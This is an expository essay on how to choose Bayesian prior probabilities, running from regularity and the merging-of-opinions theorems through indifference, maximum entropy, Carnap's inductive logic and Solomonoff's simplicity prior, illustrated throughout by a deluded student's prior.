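At first the student thinks it very unlikely that his examiners are jealous. After six failures he is almost certain that they are, and he still gives odds of 1,001 to one that he is a genius. Those odds never fall below 1,000 to one, however often he fails, because ordinary students and geniuses with jealous examiners fail equally often. His prior is regular, since it rules out none of the three possibilities. A conspiracy theorist can protect his theory in the same way, by supposing that the conspirators plant the evidence against it. The dogmatic prior also relies on a rival hypothesis that predicts the same observations, and it too is regular, since it gives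 every computable environment some probability.

### When there are too many possibilities

In many problems nobody can have a regular prior. In an endless series of coin tosses, for example, each possibility is a complete infinite sequence of heads and tails. At most one sequence can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, at most three above 1/4, and so on, because the total cannot exceed 1. Going through these groups in turn, we could put every sequence with a positive probability on one numbered list. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can contain all the infinite sequences. A set too large to list is called uncountable, and every prior on an uncountable set must give most individual possibilities a probability of zero, at least if probabilities are ordinary numbers.

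A zero of this kind need not mean a closed mind. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair gives each infinite sequence of tosses a probability of zero, because the probability of its first n tosses is 1/2^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Statisticians therefore often ask for a weaker condition called full support. In this example, it means that the prior gives a positive probability to every finite run of heads and tails, and so to anything that anyone could actually observe.

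Even such a prior excludes a great deal. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, notes that in spaces like this one every prior gives probability zero to some set that is very large in one mathematical sense. He sees this as a strong bias that no evidence can refute. So on an uncountable set, an open-minded person still has to exclude something, and coherence doesn't determine what.

### Whether evidence washes priors out

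Subjectivists have long replied that the choice of prior matters little in the end, because people with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates. For example, before drawing from the urn, Ruth gave urn A odds of 2 to 3 and Paul gave it odds of 1 to 9. Each red ball triples the odds and each white ball divides them by three. Suppose the urn is A and they make twenty draws, putting the ball back each time. They can expect about fifteen red balls and five white, which would multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. Ruth's odds would then be 39,366 to 1 and Paul's 6,561 to 1. Hers would still be six times his, but both would be more than 99.9 per cent sure of urn A and would accept the bet.

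Savage proved a general result of this kind in 1954. If finitely many investigators consider the same finite list of hypotheses, none gives any hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1, and all see the same growing random sample, then with a probability approaching 1 they will all come to concentrate their credence on the true hypothesis. Cisewski and colleagues describe how Savage used this result to answer other statisticians, who had complained that science needed objectivity and that he offered only personal opinion. He replied that objectivity could consist in agreement reached through shared evidence.

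The result assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and that the hypotheses predict different data. As Belot points out, a series of tosses may show which way a coin is biased, but not whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The student's table also fails the second condition, because his "ordinary" and "jealous" columns predict the same results.

Longer lists of hypotheses cause further problems. In 1963 the statistician David Freedman studied repeated trials with fixed but unknown chances, such as throws of a loaded die. A prior has full support if it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of every hypothesis, however small. Any such prior leads to the truth with probability 1 if each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, but full support isn't enough if there are infinitely many. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses there is a prior that gives some probability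 to every neighbourhood of the first, but leads the agent towards certainty in the second when the first is true. Some priors lead to the truth whichever hypothesis is true, but most priors with full support, in Belot's sense of "most", fail for most hypotheses.

These results set no limit on how long agreement will take. For any number of exams, there are starting odds that obey Cromwell's rule but would leave the student almost certain of his genius after failing them all. Enough fair exams would change his mind, but he has to decide now whether to give up economics, and his prior still determines that decision.

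### The merging of opinions

In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agreement that doesn't need random samples or a list of statistical hypotheses. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets it out. Two agents with priors P and Q watch the same endless stream of data. Suppose that every event to which P gives probability 0 also has probability 0 under Q. Mathematicians then say that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. The theorem says that, with probability 1 according to Q,

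sup over A of |P(A given the first n observations) − Q(A given the first n observations)| → 0 as n grows

Here A is any event in the stream's future, such as "the next toss is heads" or "heads comes up infinitely often", and "sup" gives the largest gap between the two agents' probabilities over all such events. So the agent with prior Q is certain that their disagreement about the future will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both agents are certain of this. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, put the two-way condition more plainly as a requirement that the agents agree on which events are possible.

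That is a much stronger condition than full support. Suppose Ruth is sure that a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads on each toss, and Paul is sure that the chance is 0.6. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability. But Ruth is certain that the share of heads will settle at 50 per cent in the long run, and Paul is certain of 60 per cent, so each gives probability zero to what the other expects. They will always disagree about the chance of heads on the next toss. If each had given the other's view a probability of one in a million, they would have met the condition and their predictions would merge.

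The deluded student and his professors are in a similar position. He gives zero probability to his being ordinary and they give it a substantial one, so they may never agree, however many exams he takes. When the possibilities are uncountable, everyone has to give some of them zero probability, and two people who try to keep an open mind may still exclude different ones. The theorem describes what happens when two people exclude the same possibilities, but it gives neither of them a reason to adopt the other's exclusions.

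Merging is also agreement about future observations, and people can reach it while permanently disagreeing about what produces them. Two people may agree perfectly about every toss of a coin without ever agreeing on whether it is a dime. Merging also requires that people see the same data, and the woman who fears a curse makes sure she never sees the data that would correct her.

### Certain of one's own success

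These theorems establish what happens "with probability 1" according to the agent's own probabilities. In "Bayesian Orgulity" ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot objects on this basis that coherence forces Bayesians to be arrogant.

Suppose Ruth watches an endless string of 0s and 1s and wants to know whether it is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block of digits forever. No finite stretch can settle the question. Belot counts her as successful if her probability that the string is periodic eventually stays at or above 1/2 when it is periodic, and eventually stays below 1/2 when it is not.

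Her prior gives equal weight to the view that the digits come from tosses of a fair coin and the view that the string is periodic. She lists all the periodic strings, starting with the string of all 0s, and gives them 9/10, 9/100, 9/1000 and so on of her credence in the periodic view. If she sees ten 0s, the weight of the fair-coin view is divided by 1,024 and she is more than 99.8 per cent sure that the string is periodic. Suppose that every digit after that contradicts whichever periodic string she currently thinks most probable. Each of these digits halves the weight of the fair-coin view but divides the weight of the periodic view by nine or more, so after at most five of them she thinks the string probably isn't periodic. The digits can then follow another periodic string until she again thinks the string is probably periodic, then break that pattern too. If this continues forever, she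 never settles on an answer.

Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many strings, and that any finite beginning can be extended to a string on which the prior fails. He calls a prior open-minded about the question if no finite amount of data could fix for good which side of 1/2 the agent is on. For such priors, failure is typical in the following sense. If two players build a string by taking turns to add blocks of digits, the second can make the agent fail whatever the first does, by adding, on every turn, digits that push the agent above 1/2 and then digits that push the agent below it.

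Yet Ruth must give her own failure a probability of zero. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* states the underlying theorem that a Bayesian agent believes she will converge to the truth about any hypothesis about the sequence. Belot objects that she isn't allowed to think she might fail, even though she can describe the strings that would defeat her. Shifting some probability onto those strings doesn't help, because her new prior will fail on others and she will have to be just as certain of avoiding them. Belot doesn't blame her for the possibility of failing, since any other method of answering the question would also fail on some strings.

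Belot argues that the troublesome strings can't be dismissed as sceptical fantasies, like the idea that all our experience is a dream, because observation would eventually refute every false hypothesis about which string we are observing. Belot also objects to forbidding open-minded priors for such questions. Suppose a scientist records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is nearer to the planet's centre. She thinks the motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic in some very complicated way. Belot finds it implausible that rationality requires her to believe that some finite record could settle the matter for good.

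Cisewski and colleagues reply that Belot's notion of what is typical is a poor guide to credences. In the two-player game's sense, it is typical for the running share of 1s to swing forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1. Someone who gave probability zero to everything atypical would have to be certain of these swings, and no evidence would change her mind. She would also have to reject the ordinary assumption that a fair coin's share of heads settles near one half, which would be arrogant too. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* objects that Belot never endorsed conditions as strong as those Cisewski and colleagues attribute to him. His complaint could hold without them, because it also rests on the simpler point that no prior is free of failures.

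*Bayesian humility* (Elga, 2015) shows how a Bayesian can be modest. The theorem that makes Ruth certain of success assumes countable additivity, which extends the third axiom of probability to infinite lists. Under this requirement, if infinitely many numbered possibilities exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti rejected it because he wanted to allow for a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every ticket has probability zero and yet some ticket is certain to win. Bayesians who follow him are free to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. But some of the priors that allow this modesty can also lead an agent towards certainty in a falsehood. Brian Weatherson takes another route in his reply to *Bayesian Orgulity*, titled "For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision".

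Belot's objection may well count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, but it doesn't help much in choosing between priors, because every countably additive prior has the same defect. The student's case is more troubling for anyone who requires only coherence and an open mind, because his prior is plainly worse than his professors', yet both can meet that standard.

Cisewski and her colleagues suggest looking at how people with rival opinions respond to shared evidence. If new facts can't resolve a dispute, someone's credences may have been immodest to begin with. By this test, the student's credences would be suspect because he will never agree with his professors. But they will never agree with him either, and the disagreement alone doesn't show who started in the wrong place. The test would also find no problem in a department where everyone shared the student's opinion of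 himself.

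## Priors meant to express ignorance

The deluded student gives odds of a million to one that he is a genius before he has sat any exams. One objection is that he has no evidence for such confidence. If he had started at even odds, one failed exam would have left him at ten to one against. So perhaps a reasonable prior adds nothing to what the agent knows. If she knows nothing about a question, her prior should express complete ignorance, and if she knows a little, it should express only that.

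The American physicist Edwin Jaynes was the best-known defender of this view. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) starts from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same prior probabilities. Philosophers call people who accept this objective Bayesians. Jaynes thought that personal probability "belongs to the field of psychology and has no place in applied statistics". He thought an engineer's opinion of a machine deserves respect because of the calculations behind it, and that a statistician should use those calculations directly. He still needed a rule for turning information, or the lack of it, into a prior.

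### Equal shares

Under the oldest such rule, the principle of indifference, an agent who has no more reason to believe any one of several alternatives than any other should give them all the same probability. If Ruth knew nothing about her host, she would give each urn a probability of 1/2. If a prize is behind one of three doors, each door gets 1/3. Pierre-Simon Laplace built his theory of probability on this idea around 1800, and Keynes named it in 1921, though he was critical of it.

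The difficulty is that we can often divide up the alternatives in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) adapts an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and we know nothing else about it. What is the probability that the next cube's sides are at most half a foot long?

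- If we spread our probability evenly over the possible sides, the answer is 1/2.
- A cube with a side of half a foot has faces of 1/4 of a square foot, so if we spread our probability evenly over the possible areas, the answer is 1/4.
- The same cube has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, so if we spread our probability evenly over the possible volumes, the answer is 1/8.

We are as ignorant of the volume as of the side, so the principle supports each answer equally. Someone who used it to price bets might buy a ticket for $50 that pays $100 if the side is at most half a foot, then sell it for $12.50 when a bookmaker described it as a bet on the volume.

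Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, discusses an example of Keynes's that involves no geometry. We haven't seen the cover of a certain book. It is either red or not red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning black and blue each get 1/2, and the total is more than 1. We can't fix this by dividing the possibilities as finely as we can and giving equal shares only to the smallest pieces, because colours have no smallest pieces and we can measure them in different ways. The wavelengths from 400 to 500 nanometres and from 600 to 700 cover equal ranges, but as frequencies the first range is more than twice as wide as the second.

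The remedy can also fail when there are finitely many possibilities. In another of Norton's examples, someone has picked a square on a diamond-shaped board. The five rows have 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares, and so do the five columns. If every row is equally probable, the single squares at the top and bottom have a probability of 1/5 each. Both are in the middle column, so that column has a probability of at least 2/5, not the 1/5 it would have if every column were equally probable. We could give each of the 13 squares a probability of 1/13, but then neither the rows nor the columns are equally probable, even though we have no more reason to favour one row over another than one square over another.

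The student could take advantage of this. If he gives equal prior probability to "ordinary" and "genius", he soon learns the truth. But if he splits "genius" into "genius with fair examiners" and "genius with jealous examiners", and gives all three hypotheses equal prior probability, his probability of being a genius never falls below 1/2, however many exams he fails.

Physicists had to discover the right division by experiment. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states. If we keep track of which particle is which, there are four arrangements, and the principle gives a probability of 1/4 to both particles being in the first state. If we count only how many are in each state, there are three arrangements and that probability is 1/3. Photons follow the second count. Electrons follow neither, because two of them can't share a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes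 that the first count doesn't fit any known particle, and that nobody could have worked any of this out in advance.

Even our confidence in fair coins and dice may come from experience. *An empirical approach to symmetry and probability* argues that we need an empirical explanation of why predictions based on symmetry succeed. It also argues that symmetries we can recognise without evidence need never constrain our probabilities, including our initial ones.

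### The symmetries of a problem

Jaynes agreed that we can't trust our sense of which events are equally possible. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he proposed being indifferent between problems instead of events. If two problems are the same in every respect we know of, they should have the same answer.

He tried this on a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. Someone throws a long straw so that it lands across a circle. How probable is it that the part inside the circle is longer than one side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in the circle? The answer is 1/2 if the middle of that part is equally likely to be at any distance from the circle's centre, 1/3 if the straw is equally likely to cross the circle's edge at any point, and 1/4 if the middle is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle.

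Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so if it has a single answer, that answer must stay the same when we shrink the circle or move it slightly. Straws that cross one circle at evenly spread points won't cross a smaller circle inside it at evenly spread points, which rules out 1/3. Straws whose middles are evenly spread over one circle won't have evenly spread middles in another circle slightly to one side, which rules out 1/4 and leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then threw broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths inside the circle in 128 successful throws closely matched his prediction.

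Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the method doesn't settle the matter because it can also produce every other answer that the principle of indifference gives. Drory describes another simple experiment that supports a different symmetry-based answer from the one Jaynes gave, and concludes that we still have to specify how the straw is selected. Jaynes accepted that a precise machine could throw straws to produce any result we liked. His prediction depended on a fact about the thrower, who had to have too little skill to aim.

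The same method partly solves the cube factory problem. Suppose nothing depends on our unit of length. Then a side between 1 and 2 must be as probable as a side between 2 and 4, since doubling every length is the same as changing the unit. The prior must therefore give equal weight to every doubling. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys had already recommended such a prior for quantities that must be positive, because it gives the same answers for a quantity and for its square or cube. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, tests it on cubes with sides between 1 and 3. The probability that the side is at most 2 is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The areas range from 1 to 9, and the probability that the area is at most 4 is log 4 / log 9, also about 0.63.

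This doesn't work for the original factory. Between 1 and 0 we can halve a length infinitely many times, and each halving would need the same weight, so the weights couldn't add up to 1. Van Fraassen also gives a case, due to the philosopher Peter Milne, in which the repair leads to a contradiction. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half is water is about 0.27 if we apply the rule to the proportion of water, but 0.5 if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes knew of the wine-and-water problem and admitted that he couldn't see how to apply his method to it. He suggested that the problem leaves so much open that no answer can respect all its symmetries.

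### Maximum entropy

Jaynes had another rule for an agent who knows something, but not enough to determine her prior. It uses a quantity called entropy, which measures how evenly a prior is spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the agent picks the prior with the most entropy among those that fit her information. American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference*, a review of Jaynes's book on probability, explains that this prior is best because it does "not imply more than you know".

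Suppose we know only that a die averages 4.5 over many rolls, where a fair die would average 3.5. We could give 4 and 5 a probability of 1/2 each, which has the right average, but then we would be certain that the other four faces never come up, and nobody has told us that. The formula in "Prior Probabilities" makes each face more probable than the one before it by a constant factor. For an average of 4.5 the factor is about 1.45:

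| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

With natural logarithms, this prior has an entropy of 1.61, compared with 0.69 for the one that allows only 4 and 5. If we didn't know the average, the principle of maximum entropy would give each face a probability of 1/6, and the prior's entropy would be 1.79. The principle of indifference is therefore a special case of maximum entropy for finite lists.

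Jaynes proved that, among long sequences of rolls with an average of 4.5, more have the proportions in such a table than any other proportions. He also reported that in several years of work in physics and engineering he had never found a discrete problem where the principle gave an unreasonable result. But counting sequences helps us predict rolls only if we already regard the sequences as equally probable.

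The principle of maximum entropy doesn't help with the cube factory either. To calculate the entropy of a prior over a continuous quantity, we must first choose a measure that says which ranges count as equal. Jaynes admitted that this measure is, apart from a constant factor, the prior for complete ignorance. So we have to choose between side length and volume before we can apply the principle.

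### Three priors for one coin

These methods can disagree even about a coin that may be biased. Let p be its unknown chance of landing heads. Laplace treated all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, the probability of heads after s heads in n tosses is (s + 1)/(n + 2), a result called the rule of succession.

Jeffreys had a more general rule, based on how easily data can distinguish between hypotheses. If p is a coin's chance of heads, it takes about seventeen times as many tosses to distinguish p = 0.50 from 0.51 as to distinguish 0.01 from 0.02. The Jeffreys prior therefore gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. Its weight at each point is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much information one observation provides about p and equals 1/(p(1 − p)) for a coin. The rule is appealing because it yields the same beliefs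 whether we describe the coin by its chance of heads, its odds or another equivalent quantity.

Jaynes defended a third prior, which statisticians name after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Jaynes imagined a crowd of people with conflicting beliefs about how probable an event is. A new piece of evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. He reasoned that if the crowd as a whole is completely ignorant, the spread of opinion should look the same afterwards. This holds only if the spread gives equal weight to every doubling of the odds.

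| Prior | Weight at p, proportional to | Probability of heads after one head | After 100 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | 2/3 | 101/102 |
| Jeffreys | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 3/4 | 201/202 |
| Haldane | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 1 | 1 |

The weights in Haldane's prior add up to infinity, so it isn't strictly a probability distribution, and the 1s in its row are limits. Updating it on one head and one tail gives Laplace's prior, so by Haldane's standard, someone who starts with Laplace's prior is acting as if she had already seen those two tosses.

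Jaynes supported his choice of prior with the example of a chemist who finds a jar of an unknown compound. When one sample dissolves in water, she concludes that the rest will too, yet Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. This is a fair criticism of Laplace's rule, but nobody should be certain that a coin will always land heads because it did so once. The chemist's conclusion depends on knowing that samples of a compound tend to behave alike, which coin tosses usually don't, so the example doesn't show what someone who knew nothing should think.

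The Jeffreys prior depends on the planned experiment, because it is calculated from the Fisher information, which depends on that plan. Suppose Ruth plans to toss a coin once, and it lands heads. Her probability for another head is then 3/4. If she had planned to keep tossing until the first head, her prior would have been different and the same toss would have left her at 2/3, even though her plan is not evidence about the coin.

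### When ignorance forbids learning

All three of these priors let an agent learn from tosses because they spread her belief over possible chances. She could instead spread it over the sequences of heads and tails themselves. There are eight sequences of three tosses, and this table compares giving them equal shares with giving equal shares to the possible numbers of heads:

| Heads in three tosses | Number of sequences | Each sequence, if all sequences are equal | Each sequence, if all numbers of heads are equal |
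|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first toss is heads. If all sequences are equally probable, the probability of a second head is 1/2, because half of the sequences that start with heads also have heads on the second toss. If all numbers of heads are equally probable, it is 2/3, which is Laplace's answer. After a hundred heads, an agent with this second prior gives the next head a probability of 101/102. An agent with the first prior still gives it 1/2, and so learns nothing from the tosses, like the person who saw a hundred black ravens.

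Her prior has the most entropy, and Jaynes wrote that if we have no information about correlations between trials, we shouldn't assume that there are any. But assuming that there are none means being certain that past tosses provide no information about future ones, which is a very strong opinion for someone who doesn't know whether the past is a guide to the future.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions critics who would represent complete ignorance by an imprecise probability that covers the whole range from 0 to 1. This can also prevent learning. Drawing a red ball triples Ruth's odds for urn A, but if those odds could be anything above zero before the draw, they still could be afterward. Norton goes further and argues against using probabilities to represent ignorance. On his account, a completely ignorant person gives the same degree of support to every claim that logic leaves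 open. "Exactly one head in two tosses" then has no more support than "heads, then tails", so degrees of support can't add up as probabilities do. His account may well describe ignorance better, but an agent needs numbers that add up to calculate an expected utility.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap shared Keynes's hope of measuring evidential support by reason alone. In 1950 he favoured giving equal shares to the numbers of individuals of each kind, as in the last column of the table. He later replaced this single answer with a whole family. Suppose someone has observed s individuals and sorted them into k kinds, and s_j of them are of kind j. The probability that the next one is of kind j is

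(s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

Here λ (lambda) works like a number of imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds. The larger it is, the more real observations it takes to change the agent's mind. Carnap's derivation requires more than two kinds, but if we apply the formula to a coin, λ = 2 gives Laplace's answers, λ = 1 gives Jeffreys's and λ = 0 gives Haldane's. With λ = 100, a hundred heads in a row raise the probability of another head only to 3/4. As λ grows without limit, the agent's prior approaches the prior under which the agent never learns from observations.

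Choosing λ means deciding how much to trust experience before having any. A low value suits a world where individuals of the same sort are much alike, and a high value suits one where they vary at random. An ignorant agent doesn't know which world she lives in, so she has no basis for choosing between them. Any positive value also commits her to giving zero credence to a law that covers infinitely many cases. With λ = 2, after a hundred heads she gives a probability of about 1/2 to another hundred in a row, but only 1 per cent to another ten thousand, and the probability approaches zero as the predicted run gets longer.

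Mathematicians including Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská have developed Carnap's project into a field called pure inductive logic. They write down principles that a rational initial prior should arguably satisfy, then prove which priors satisfy them. No prior can satisfy all the appealing principles. For example, one says that swapping two individuals' names should make no difference, and another says that claims about entirely separate individuals should be irrelevant to each other. Any prior that satisfies both treats each individual as a roll of a die whose chances are already known, which rules out learning about one individual from others.

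Principles meant to allow learning also conflict. Suppose Ruth is recording the species and colour of birds. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson proposed that her probability that the next bird is a black raven should depend only on how many birds she has seen and how many of them were black ravens, and not on how the others divided among white ravens, black swans and white swans. Under another principle, learning that one bird is a black raven should never make her less confident that another bird is a raven, whatever else she knows. The same goes for any other pair of descriptions where the first implies the second. If we also require that names don't matter, Johnson's principle leaves only Carnap's family of priors. The principle about ravens, together with regularity and symmetry between individuals and between kinds of bird, leaves a different family. The only regular prior in both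 families is the one under which the birds Ruth has seen never change her probabilities for the birds she hasn't.

### Who fixes the problem

An objective Bayesian can reply that these rules were meant only for problems that someone has already specified. We should spread our probability evenly over the side lengths if a saw cuts the cubes to random lengths, but over the volumes if a machine pours random amounts of metal into moulds. These are different problems, so their different answers aren't a paradox. Jaynes argued that the statement of a problem should include everything we would expect, by common sense, to possibly affect the result. Anything it omits then defines a symmetry, which means that changing the omitted detail must not change the answer. For instance, nobody states the order of the cards before a shuffle, so the probability of a poker hand must not depend on it. If the hands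 we are dealt do depend on it, we conclude that the dealer didn't shuffle properly, not that probability theory is wrong. Jaynes also pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had used equally possible cases to predict the viscosity of gases, and that experiments had confirmed his prediction.

This is a good defence of what physicists and statisticians do, but someone still has to specify the problem. Van Fraassen replies that doing so "involves substantive assumptions" about which quantities matter and how they are structured. He says that when a prediction succeeds, nature happens to fit the model. We could visit the factory to find out whether it uses a saw or moulds, but our prior would then rest on what we had learned there.

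The rules of a game can sometimes determine which possibilities should be equally likely. *Statistical Games* (Konczer, 2024) describes a game in which one player secretly chooses either scenario A, in which two cards are both blank, or scenario B, in which one of the two is marked. The other player looks at one card and guesses the scenario. The first player does best by making the three possible layouts equally likely, which gives scenario A a probability of 1/3 rather than 1/2. This is a sound reason for equal probabilities when an opponent is trying to outwit us, but it doesn't apply to a cube factory, where there is no opponent.

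Some philosophers still think the principle of indifference can be saved. *The Indifference Principle, its Paradoxes and Kolmogorov's Probability Space* argues that this depends on whether there is a suitable set of mathematical constraints linking different descriptions of the same events. It considers the question undecided because nobody has proved that such a set exists or that none can.

Even if someone found those constraints, an initial prior would still have to cover every hypothesis the agent might ever consider, and there may be infinitely many. If she gave each hypothesis on an infinite list the same positive probability, the total would be infinite. She can give each one zero only if she rejects countable additivity, as de Finetti did. If she accepts it, some hypotheses must start with more probability than others.

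## Priors that favour simple hypotheses

An agent who must give some hypotheses more probability than others needs a way to rank them. Symmetry can't provide one, because it only identifies which hypotheses should rank equally. The most popular proposal is to favour simpler hypotheses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* describes Occam's razor, the view that when several theories fit the data and are otherwise equally good, we should prefer the simplest. The razor is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, though the idea is older.

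A preference for simplicity also lets an agent learn from what she observes. "All ravens are black" and "the first hundred ravens are black and the rest are white" fit a hundred black ravens equally well, so observing those ravens doesn't favour either hypothesis over the other. If she gave the first hypothesis much more probability at the start, it still has much more now, which gives her reason to expect the next raven to be black.

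To turn this preference into a prior, we need a way to measure simplicity. Ray Solomonoff proposed a measure based on computer programs in the early 1960s. Sterkenburg (2016) explains in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that Solomonoff was pursuing Carnap's project with new tools and, like Carnap, wanted a prior that didn't depend on any facts about the world.

### Program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of binary digits (bits) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal machine. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print it with a loop. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print it.

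To get from lengths to probabilities, imagine feeding the machine the results of fair coin tosses as its program. The chance that the first n tosses spell out one particular program of n bits is 2^−n. Solomonoff's prior gives a string x the probability that the machine's output will begin with x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out any program that only adds digits to the end of another program already in it. A program of 10 bits contributes about a thousandth, and one of 30 bits about a billionth. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that a string is more probable if shorter programs produce it and also if more programs do. In practice the shortest programs matter most. For a close relative of this prior, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that a string's probability is 2^−K to within a constant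 factor, where K is the string's complexity.

We can write the ravens as a string, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Neth gives toy Python programs for similar strings. Printing 0 forever takes two lines, while printing ten 0s and then 1s forever takes six, because the program has to count. Suppose that on some machine "all black" takes 30 bits and "a hundred black, then white" takes 45. The first hypothesis starts with 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight of the second, and keeps that advantage after a hundred black ravens. Solomonoff's prior gives some credence to every law that a program can carry out, whereas Carnap's rule with a positive λ gave none to a law covering infinitely many cases.

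It also limits how many mistakes an agent can make. Suppose a program of n bits produces the data. However long the string gets, its probability can't fall below 2^−n, because that program alone contributes that much. Whenever the agent thinks the wrong digit is more likely, she has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the string so far at least halves. That probability starts at no more than 1 and can halve only n times before it reaches 2^−n, so she makes at most n mistakes, even if she predicts forever.

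Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for data that involve chance, such as tosses of a biased coin. Sterkenburg measures the agent's error on each prediction as her expected loss minus that of someone who knows the true chances. The sum of these errors over all her predictions can't exceed −log₂ W, where W is the weight that the machine gives to the process behind the data. That process must be one that a computer can at least approximate.

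### What a constant can hide

All these lengths depend on the machine. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin independently found a theorem that limits how much they depend on it, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal machines U and V of the usual kind, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

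K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c

This is because each machine can run the other's programs through a translator. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages LISP and Python. Anyone with a short LISP program for a string can put a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string. The constant may be large, but it hardly matters for a long enough string.

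In the prior, however, a constant number of extra bits becomes a constant factor. If translation costs 20 bits, the weights that two machines give to a hypothesis can differ by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The odds between two hypotheses can differ by even more:

| | Shortest program on U | Shortest program on V |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 10 bits | 30 bits |
| Second hypothesis | 30 bits | 10 bits |

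If we count only these programs, U gives odds of about a million to one for the first hypothesis, and V gives about the same odds against it. The deluded student, who also started with odds of a million to one, could defend them as a preference for simplicity if he chose a machine on which "genius" takes 20 fewer bits to describe than "ordinary".

The theorem doesn't limit the constant to 20. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with a natural machine and a string of a million random digits, to which the machine assigns a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. He then builds a second machine that prints that string if its program is a single 0. If the program starts with a 1, the second machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the natural machine would. The second machine is also universal, but it assigns the string a probability of at least 1/2.

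The philosopher Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty in 1955 without mentioning computers. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that emeralds dug up after 2100 will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

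Whether a word's definition has to mention a date depends on which words a language starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that "green" is simpler. Suppose people grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where a bleen thing is blue if someone examines it before 2100 and green otherwise. They would need a date to define "green", because a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before 2100, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

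Neth applies this to machines. On a "gruesome" machine, the program that outputs some 0s followed by 1s is shorter than the program that outputs only 0s, so an agent who uses this machine may expect a switch to 1s after a long run of 0s. He argues that Solomonoff's theory can't explain why the next digit should be a 0 unless there is a principled reason to reject such machines.

### Prediction in the long run

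Defenders of the theory reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. If translating programs from one machine to another takes 20 bits, changing machines adds at most 20 to the limit on an agent's mistakes. Neth also shows that Solomonoff priors meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition for merging once we rescale them into ordinary probabilities. No event has probability zero on one machine and a positive probability on another, so any two agents who use these priors are certain that their predictions will merge. "Certain" again means that they give this probability 1, and there are sequences on which they never agree.

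According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in the field tend to regard the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant and to prove only theorems that hold for every such machine. This is sensible mathematics, but it leaves out most of what an agent wants from a prior. For example, she can't use these theorems to work out what colour to expect the next emerald to be.

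She also cannot calculate Solomonoff's prior. To find the shortest program that prints a string, she would have to know which shorter programs will eventually print it and which will run forever, and no algorithm can determine this in every case. She can instead set a time limit and use the shortest program found within it. Solomonoff thought his prior could still serve as a "gold standard" for such approximations.

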